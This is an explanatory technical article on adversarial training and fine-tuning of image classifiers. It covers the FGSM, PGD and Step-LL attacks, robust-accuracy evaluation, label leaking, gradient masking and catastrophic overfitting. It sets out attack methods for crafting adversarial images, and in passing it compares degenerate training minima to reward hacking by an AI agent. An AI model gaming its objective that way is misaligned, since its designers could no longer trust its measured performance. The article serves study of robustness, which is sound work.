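# The limits of adversarial training when a model is fine-tuned from a pre-trained network

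## Adversarial training, fine-tuning and the two meanings of transfer

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters the training examples so that the network fails on them, and the network learns from the altered versions. In fine-tuning, a far more common practice, developers take a network already trained on a large dataset and continue training it on a smaller one for their own task. Developers can combine the two by fine-tuning an adversarially trained network or by using adversarial training during fine-tuning. Depending on the method, the resulting model may keep most of the original network's resistance or none of it.

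Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a grid of pixel values and give out a label.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated one on GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection. They changed each value in a photo by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the model's label for the photo changed.

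To define "slightly", researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε. Usually, the attacker may change every pixel value at once, but none by more than ε. This rule is written ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the max norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest single change. The scale needs to be stated because pixel values run from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others, so 8, 8/255 and 0.031 are practically the same budget. Some papers instead limit the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm), and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 cannot be compared with a per-pixel budget of 8/255. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

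### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image and y is its correct label. D is the distribution of images and labels, and E is the average over it. δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of changes that the budget allows. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

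In the inner maximum, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and finds the allowed change that does the most damage. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights for which even the worst allowed change does little damage. If S contains only δ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

In practice the algorithm alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, it attacks the current network, replaces the images with their attacked versions and takes an ordinary training step on those. That step changes the weights, so the next batch needs new attacks, and the method therefore takes a lot of computation. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies the procedure when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

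A small value of the objective would be a guarantee, since the maximum covers every allowed change. But the attack only approximates the maximum, so the result of training depends on how good the attack is.

### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest attack in wide use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

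The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. It needs one gradient computation, which makes it a single-step attack. (Step-LL, a close variant, steps towards the class that the model rates least likely.)

A logistic regression with three inputs shows how FGSM works. Its weights are w = (2, −3, 1), it has no constant term, and the correct label for the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) is "yes". The score is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a 62% probability of "yes". The loss is 0.47 and its gradient with respect to x is about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), so the signs are (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, FGSM moves the input to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The new score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which lowers the probability of "yes"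 to 47.5%, changes the answer to "no" and raises the loss to 0.74.

The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (2 + 3 + 1). That sum grows with the number of inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the weights had the same average size as here, an ε of about 0.0001 would produce the same fall.

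For a linear model like this one FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. In a deep network the gradient itself changes as the input moves, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step has size α and uses the gradient at the current point xᵗ. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

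Their case for PGD was empirical. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Networks they trained on FGSM examples at large budgets had no resistance to PGD. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced failures of single-step training to gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs still exist but the model's gradients are a poor guide to them.

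### What a robust accuracy figure depends on

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, define it strictly as the probability that the prediction stays correct under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so published figures are measured with particular attacks. Each figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

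Much depends on what the attacker has. In a white-box attack the attacker computes the changes with the target model's own weights. In a transfer attack the attacker computes them on some other model and then feeds the altered inputs to the target. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with one set of weights and one budget of 8/255, gave all of these results:

| Attack | Model used to compute it | Accuracy |
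|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% |

Anyone who tested only with attacks from the ordinary copy would have thought the network almost immune.

Even white-box PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) identified one reason in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any predictions. To address the problem, they proposed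 AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and counts the model as beaten on an image if any of them succeeds.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models that had no random components. They measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the gap was more than ten percentage points in 13. One CIFAR-10 defence dropped from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 31.4% to zero. The model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is fairly good evidence that PGD training had made the model more resistant and had not just made its gradients less useful to an attacker.

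Reporting has become more careful since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical. It reports results under FGSM, PGD with two different numbers of steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which uses a different loss) and AutoAttack, with a default budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, even flags an entry for using a budget of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

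On the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list at a budget of 8/255, the most robust model reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on average, depending on the dataset and the budget. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to judge without the clean accuracy.

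### Encoders, heads and ways of fine-tuning

A model that someone has adapted from a pre-trained network is a downstream model. It has two parts:

$$f(x) = h\big(g(x)\big)$$

The encoder g turns the image into a list of features, and its weights θ_g come from the pre-trained network. The head h turns those features into an answer. Its weights θ_h usually start out random because the new task has its own labels. The head can be very small compared with the encoder. When Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) moved an ImageNet network to a task with 100 classes in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, the head had about 2,048 × 100 weights.

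Frozen-feature transfer trains θ_h on the new task and leaves θ_g alone. If the head is a single linear layer, the literature calls this linear probing. Full fine-tuning trains θ_g and θ_h together. In both cases the ordinary objective is to minimise the average of L(h(g(x)), y) over the new task's data. Adversarial fine-tuning puts the attacker's maximum back in, and minimises the average of

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(h(g(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

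over the same data. It can update the whole model or the head alone. The price is computation: with ten attack steps per image, training costs about ten times as much, by the estimate in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025).

Fine-tuning does not automatically preserve robustness. Adversarial pre-training lowers the worst-case loss for one set of weights, on one collection of images, with one set of labels, and fine-tuning can change all three. A new head may give large weight to features that barely mattered for the old labels, so that a small shift in them now changes the answer. The new images may lie in regions where the encoder was never trained against attacks. The ordinary objective also measures only the loss at δ = 0. It rates two sets of weights equally if they fit the clean images equally well, even if one fails at 1/255, so nothing in the training keeps the weights near the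 robust solution. Shafahi and colleagues say that a network retrained in this way "forgets" its robust features.

### Attacks that transfer and robustness that transfers

The word "transfer" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse because both involve a pair of models.

An attack transfers when an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. This kind of transfer passes altered images between models without passing any weights. Goodfellow and colleagues saw it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Examples made on an ordinary network gave an adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%, while examples made on the adversarially trained network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%.

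Robustness transfers when a downstream model resists attacks because its pre-trained network did. Shafahi and colleagues use the phrase in this sense, and the robustness passed on is called inherited robustness. The downstream model starts from the pre-trained network's weights and is usually tested against new attacks computed on the downstream model itself.

Fine-tuning can involve both kinds of transfer at once, since anybody can download a public encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads the encoder, computes adversarial examples on it and uses them against models that others have fine-tuned from it. A downstream model may withstand those examples and still fail a white-box attack, so withstanding them is weak evidence that the model inherited robustness.

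### Four combinations

Pre-training and fine-tuning can each be ordinary or adversarial, which gives four combinations. The usual case is ordinary pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues note that nearly all widely used public pre-trained models are non-robust.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, measured all four on CIFAR-10. In one version of the experiment the network first learned, without labels, to tell by which multiple of 90 degrees an image was out of position. Its first three blocks then became the starting point for a ten-class classifier, and the researchers updated all the weights. They tested with 20-step white-box PGD. (They print the budget as 8/225, evidently a slip for 8/255.)

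| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.45% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 86.66% | 50.95% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 94.79% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 85.66% | 50.40% |

Robustness depended almost entirely on the fine-tuning stage. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights removed the robustness gained from adversarial pre-training, while adversarial fine-tuning reached about 50% robust accuracy after either ordinary or adversarial pre-training. Chen and colleagues stress a gain of 3.83 points from adversarial pre-training, but that figure compares their best single pre-training task, a patch-matching exercise (51.05%), with adversarial training from scratch (47.22%). Ordinary pre-training on the same task already gave 50.42%.

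The choice of which weights to fine-tune also affects robustness. When the three pre-trained blocks were frozen and the rest of the network was trained on ordinary images, the adversarially pre-trained networks kept between 2.68% and 18.22% robust accuracy, depending on the pre-training task.

Adversarial pre-training may still be useful. Both stages used CIFAR-10 images, so the downstream task had new labels but the same kind of image. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied methods that update only a small share of the weights. They found that when these methods started from an ordinary pre-trained network, the downstream model had poor robustness or none, even after adversarial fine-tuning.

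## Kurakin et al. (2016): adversarial training of one ImageNet classifier

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training as a defence only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used it to train Google's Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They started from random weights and tested on the classes they had trained on, so the experiment involved no fine-tuning. It bears on fine-tuning only indirectly, by showing how far a network's measured robustness can depend on a single attack computed with a single set of weights.

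### Step-LL and its iterated form

FGSM raises the loss on the correct label and leaves open which wrong answer the network will give. On ImageNet, the result is often a dull mistake, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Step-LL avoids this by aiming at the class that the network rates least likely:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{y}\, p(y \mid x), \qquad x_{adv} = x - \varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

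The minus sign means that the step lowers the loss for the wrong label, which makes that label more probable. Step-LL never uses the correct label. In a good classifier, the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so a successful attack might make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane.

The iterated form, Iter-LL, comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016):

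$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} - \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y_{LL})\big)\Big)$$

The same paper defines a basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM and is essentially PGD without the random starting point. Each step moves every pixel by α = 1, and Clip serves the same purpose as the projection in PGD. Both papers measure pixels from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 16 is about 6% of the range. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16.

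### The training algorithm

Each training step had four parts:

1. Take a batch of 32 clean images.
2. For 16 of them, draw a separate budget ε at random between 0 and 16.
3. Compute a Step-LL example for each of the 16, using the network's current weights, and put it in place of the original.
4. Update the weights once on the mixed batch.

With m images in the batch, k of them adversarial, the loss is

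$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i\in \mathrm{clean}} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i\in \mathrm{adv}} L(x_i^{adv}, y_i)\right)$$

Kurakin and colleagues set m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so the adversarial half of the batch carried 23% of the total weight (4.8 out of 20.8). By contrast, the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues includes only adversarial images.

Training ran on fifty machines in parallel for about 150,000 steps. The first 10,000 steps used only clean images, so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training by up to 40,000 steps made almost no difference to accuracy on clean images but lowered accuracy on adversarial examples with large budgets by up to four points.

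The budget was random because, in early attempts, networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. Each ε was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, so about half the values were below 5. Mixed batches mattered because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer according to their average and spread over the batch.

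Raising the share of adversarial images in each batch improved accuracy on adversarial examples but lowered clean accuracy. With 4 adversarial images in a batch of 32, clean accuracy was 78.3% and accuracy on Step-LL examples at ε = 16 was 65.8%. With 16, the figures were 77.6% and 75.4%. Replacing the whole batch added only 0.4 points on adversarial examples and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points. Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples gave no protection.

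### Results on single-step and iterated attacks

The accuracies below are for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and count only the network's first answer (top-1 accuracy). All the attacks are white-box. The clean figures differ slightly between tests because the tests with iterated attacks used networks trained for 140,000 steps.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
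|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step-LL | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iter-LL | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iter-LL | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

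Adversarial training raised accuracy on Step-LL examples at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. The network also resisted the other single-step attacks the researchers tried. But its accuracy on Iter-LL examples at the same ε was 1.5%, hardly better than the undefended network's 0.7%. Under the basic iterative attack, it was slightly less accurate than the undefended network at every ε.

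The undefended network's 25.9% accuracy under the basic iterative attack overstates its robustness. Iter-LL, with the same budget, reduced its accuracy to 0.7%, so harmful changes existed for nearly every image and the basic attack missed many of them. Step-LL similarly overstates the defended network's robustness at ε = 8, where the network scored higher than at ε = 2. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A single-step attack, though, always moves the full distance and may overshoot.

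The 2016 network lost only 0.8 points of clean accuracy, but it gained little beyond resistance to single-step attacks, scoring 7.5% under Iter-LL at 4/255. In later tests with AutoAttack at the same perturbation size, Bunzel reports that 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% clean accuracy. Their clean accuracy was about 8.5 points below that of ordinary models with matching architectures.

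Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterated examples, but this took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and noticeably reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary, and had some evidence that size helps. When they varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number, the larger adversarially trained networks kept a higher share of their clean accuracy under attack. With twice the usual number of filters, the share was close to 100% for single-step attacks, but no network came near that for iterated attacks.

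### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues chose Step-LL over the better-known FGSM partly because of an odd result. A network that they had trained on FGSM examples did better on FGSM examples than on clean images:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

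The attack raised the classifier's accuracy by 12.1 points at ε = 8. A competent attack never raises accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

The researchers called the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. The pattern is also simple and predictable because it comes from one gradient, and a network that sees it throughout training can learn to predict the label from it. The researchers counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified the example made with the true label but misclassified the one made without it. The effect disappeared when they used Step-LL or iterated attacks. They also tested the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Nobody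 had noticed the leaking because the attack caused so many errors on that classifier.

Later experiments support this explanation. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) computed FGSM perturbations from randomly chosen labels and found that networks trained with large budgets predicted those labels more than 90% of the time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the cause directly in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step examples with a budget of 16/255, and it finished with 76.62% accuracy on FGSM examples and 0.00% under 10-step PGD. When they added a penalty on whatever the perturbations for images of the same class had in common, the network finished with 33.99% under the same PGD attack.

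Kurakin and colleagues recommended testing with single-step attacks that do not use the true label. This removes the most obvious way for the label to leak into the test examples, but single-step tests can still be unreliable. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network by the Kurakin method, using only Step-LL adversarial examples. It scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM examples at ε = 16, but 9.2% under the basic iterative attack at ε = 4. They attributed this to the shape of the loss. A short way along the FGSM direction, the gradient pointed slightly against the gradient at the clean image, so going further in that direction lowered the loss.

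The training process may give no sign of the problem. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a CIFAR-10 network through FGSM training at 8/255. In a single epoch, its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while it still resisted FGSM and its clean accuracy rose. Pan then interpolated linearly from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Even a three-step attack was misleading, because accuracy under it rose to 86% as the network failed against ten steps. Kurakin et al. tested their ImageNet classifier near the end of training, so their results cannot distinguish such a collapse from robustness that never developed.

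### Transfer between independently trained networks

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how often adversarial examples transfer between four ordinary networks, each trained separately from scratch. Two were Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights, the third was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was an Inception v4.

For each pair, they attacked 1,000 images using the source network. They kept the images that the source had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these that the target network also got wrong. At ε = 16, with the three Inception v3 networks as sources, the results were:

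| Attack | Error rate on the source network | Transfer rate to another Inception v3 | Transfer rate to Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65–70% | 56–59% | 47–52% |
| Basic iterative | 74–79% | 40–46% | 30–33% |
| Iter-LL | 99–100% | 11–15% | 9–10% |

Attacks that fooled their source network more often produced examples that fooled other networks less often. Between the two Inception v3 networks, FGSM examples transferred 56–58% of the time and Iter-LL examples 13–15%. Examples with larger perturbations also transferred more often. Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of successful examples on the source by less than 1%, but the number that transferred by more than 20%.

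Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the source network because each further step exploits details of its weights that other networks do not share. They made a similar observation in an earlier paper, where they printed adversarial images and photographed the prints with a phone. At ε = 16, the classifier's accuracy on Iter-LL images rose from 1.0% for the original files to 60.0% for the photos, because printing and photographing destroyed the finer perturbations. Its accuracy on FGSM images was about 36% for both.

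The overfitting explanation has held up, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives it theoretical support. But the poor transfer was specific to these iterated attacks, and later multi-step attacks transferred better. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the plain iterated attack became less effective against other networks as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while a version with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, stayed effective. Another way to improve transfer is to run a multi-step attack on several networks at once. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) reports that examples made this way transfer rather easily.

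The low rates also depend on which networks the attacker and the defender have. Na and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 20-layer networks and ε = 16. The iterated attack transferred better than FGSM between networks trained in the same way. It left the target with 2.7% accuracy when both networks were ordinary, compared with 16.2% for FGSM, and with 28.5% when both were trained by the Kurakin method, compared with 82.7% for FGSM. When two adversarially trained networks had also started from the same partly trained weights, the iterated attack left only 13.4% or 18.2%, depending on which was the target. (One of these two networks had an extra term in its loss, so the comparison is not exact.) A fine-tuned model shares its starting weights with the pre-trained network, so the 13% measured on ImageNet between networks that did not share starting weights is a poor guide to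 its risk.

### The argument for indirect protection

Kurakin and colleagues concluded from these measurements that the poor transfer of iterated examples "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks". A black-box attacker does not have the model's weights, and in their experiments it relies on transfer from another network. Such an attacker should mostly fail with either single-step or iterated examples. Single-step examples transfer well, but the defended network classifies 73.9% of them correctly at ε = 16. Iterated examples defeat the defended network almost every time when the attacker computes them with that network's weights, but examples computed on another network seldom transfer.

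However, the figures for single-step and iterated attacks come from different experiments. The 73.9% is for Step-LL examples computed with the defended network's own weights. The transfer rates are for examples computed with one network and tested on another. None of the four networks in that experiment was adversarially trained, so the paper does not measure how a defended network performs on examples computed with a different network.

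Connecting the two results requires assuming that a network which resists single-step examples made from its own gradients will also resist those made from another network's. This is a natural assumption because an attack that uses the target's weights is normally the harder test. But all the adversarial examples in training came from the network's own current weights, so training could lower the loss either by making the network resist harmful changes or by gradient masking. With gradient masking, another network's gradients could still point to the harmful changes. The 1.5% under Iter-LL showed that many such changes remained, and label leaking had already shown that training on a single-step attack could make that attack useless as a test. Tramèr and colleagues made the missing measurement in 2017 and found that the defended network did worse on single-step examples from ordinary networks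 than on its own.

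## Tramèr et al. (2017): the defended classifier fails against attacks from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues tested the defended Inception v3 from the 2016 experiment on Step-LL examples from several other ImageNet classifiers, all with a budget of 16/256. The defended network misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Step-LL examples computed with its own weights raised this top-1 error rate to 26.6%, but examples from an ordinary Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. The attack that didn't use the defended network's weights therefore added about three times as much error as the one that did (14.3 percentage points against 4.6).

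A white-box attack should never be weaker than an attack transferred from another network, because an attacker who has the weights can also use the transferred examples. Here the white-box attack was weaker, which suggested gradient masking.

### Two minima of the single-step objective

To save computation, Kurakin and colleagues had replaced the inner maximum of adversarial training with the result of a single step. With FGSM as the attack (the argument for Step-LL is the same), training then solves

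$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x_{adv}(\theta),\, y)\big]$$

The altered image x_adv depends on θ because the attack uses the network's own gradient. Let M be the largest loss anywhere within the budget and A the loss that the single step reaches. No attack can exceed the maximum, so M − A is never negative, and

$$A = M - (M - A)$$

Training measures only A. It can lower A by lowering M, which makes the network more robust, or by widening the gap M − A, which makes the attack worse. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore bring the objective close to zero in two very different ways:

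$$A \approx M \approx 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \approx 0 \ll M$$

Adversarial training with a single-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. Either no allowed change to the input does much harm, or harmful changes remain and the single step misses them. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

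The size of the gap depends on how curved the loss is. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where g is the gradient and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. FGSM chooses the δ that makes the second term as large as possible and ignores the third. Doubling the budget doubles the second term but quadruples the third, so curvature matters more at large budgets.

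An invented loss for a single pixel shows how local the distortion can be. Let t be the change in the pixel's value, at most 16 units either way, and let

$$L(t) = 1 - \frac{t}{16} + \frac{1}{2}\, t\, e^{-t^2}$$

The first two terms form a straight line that falls from a loss of 2 at t = −16 to 0 at t = 16. The last term adds a small ripple that dies out within about three units of the pixel's original value, t = 0, but at that point it changes the slope from −0.06 to +0.44. FGSM follows the slope at t = 0, so it moves the pixel to t = 16, where the loss is 0. Moving it to t = −16 would have doubled the loss.

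### Tests on the defended Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of distortion in the defended network. For 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after a single-step attack, Step-LL, with the loss after an iterated attack. The Step-LL loss averaged 19% of the iterated attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the defended one. (The paper says "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats a higher figure as a better approximation, so the figures are read here as ratios.) They also tested Inception ResNet v2, where the ratio was 17% for an ordinary copy and 8% for one they trained by the 2016 method.

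The two attacks' perturbations were also less similar in direction on the defended network. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the defended one. The average gradient was larger in the defended network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), which is evidence against the explanation that adversarial training had flattened the loss around each photo and left little gradient to follow. Plots of the loss around individual photos showed sharp curvature close to the photo and a different trend further out.

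The table gives top-1 error rates. The last column is for an attack with a random first step, explained below.

| Network under attack | Clean images | Its own Step-LL examples | Step-LL examples from Inception v4 | Its own examples with a random first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, defended | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
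| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, defended | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

Both defended networks misclassified fewer of the Inception v4 examples than their undefended counterparts did, so the training had given them some real robustness, though far less than the white-box Step-LL results suggested.

Step-LL examples from the defended Inception v3 also fooled other networks less often. They gave the ordinary Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. This suggests that adversarial training had weakened the attack itself. If the defended network had only learned to recognise Step-LL patterns, its examples should have fooled networks not trained on those patterns just as often.

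Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, reached the same conclusion with a single training run. They trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on FGSM examples and saved a copy of the network after every epoch. The finished network did well on FGSM examples generated from itself and from late copies, but poorly on those from early copies. The network's gradients had become less useful to an attacker as training went on.

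### Why a random first step helps

If the gradient is misleading only close to the photo, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues built this into a single-step attack called R+FGSM:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x_{adv} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

The first step moves every pixel up or down by α at random. The second uses the rest of the budget to follow the gradient at the new point, so the attack still needs only one gradient computation. R+Step-LL adds the same random step to Step-LL. Tramèr and colleagues set α = ε/2, or 8/256.

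In the one-pixel example, the random step moves the pixel to t = 8 or t = −8. The ripple has died out at both points, so the slope has its true sign, and the second step lowers the pixel by 8. The pixel ends at t = 0 with a loss of 1 or at t = −16 with a loss of 2. In a real image, roughly half the pixels return to their original values, and the rest move by the full ε in the direction the gradient indicates.

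The attack leaves many pixels unchanged, yet it raised the defended Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. A two-step Iter-LL attack, which follows the gradient from the start, raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step for this network than its own gradient. On the defended Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack was slightly stronger, with an error rate of 41.6% against 37.5% for the attack with the random step. The random step also raised the error rates of ordinary networks by 6 to 10 points, so their loss is somewhat distorted near the photos too.

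Tramèr and colleagues tried training an MNIST network on the randomised attack, R+FGSM. It reached over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Their main remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the training examples come from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken those examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made randomised single-step training work in *Fast is better than free*. They started from a random point anywhere within the budget, took one large step and clipped the result back to the budget. The following results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, under 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

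| Attack used in training | Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The photo | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM | Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM | Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Single-step training took about 12 minutes, and PGD training took 69. To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on small MNIST networks. For 96.8% of the test images, the solver proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on the 0–1 scale) could make the FGSM-trained network misclassify the image. The figure for a PGD-trained network was 96.7%. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures because the proof does not rely on an attack.

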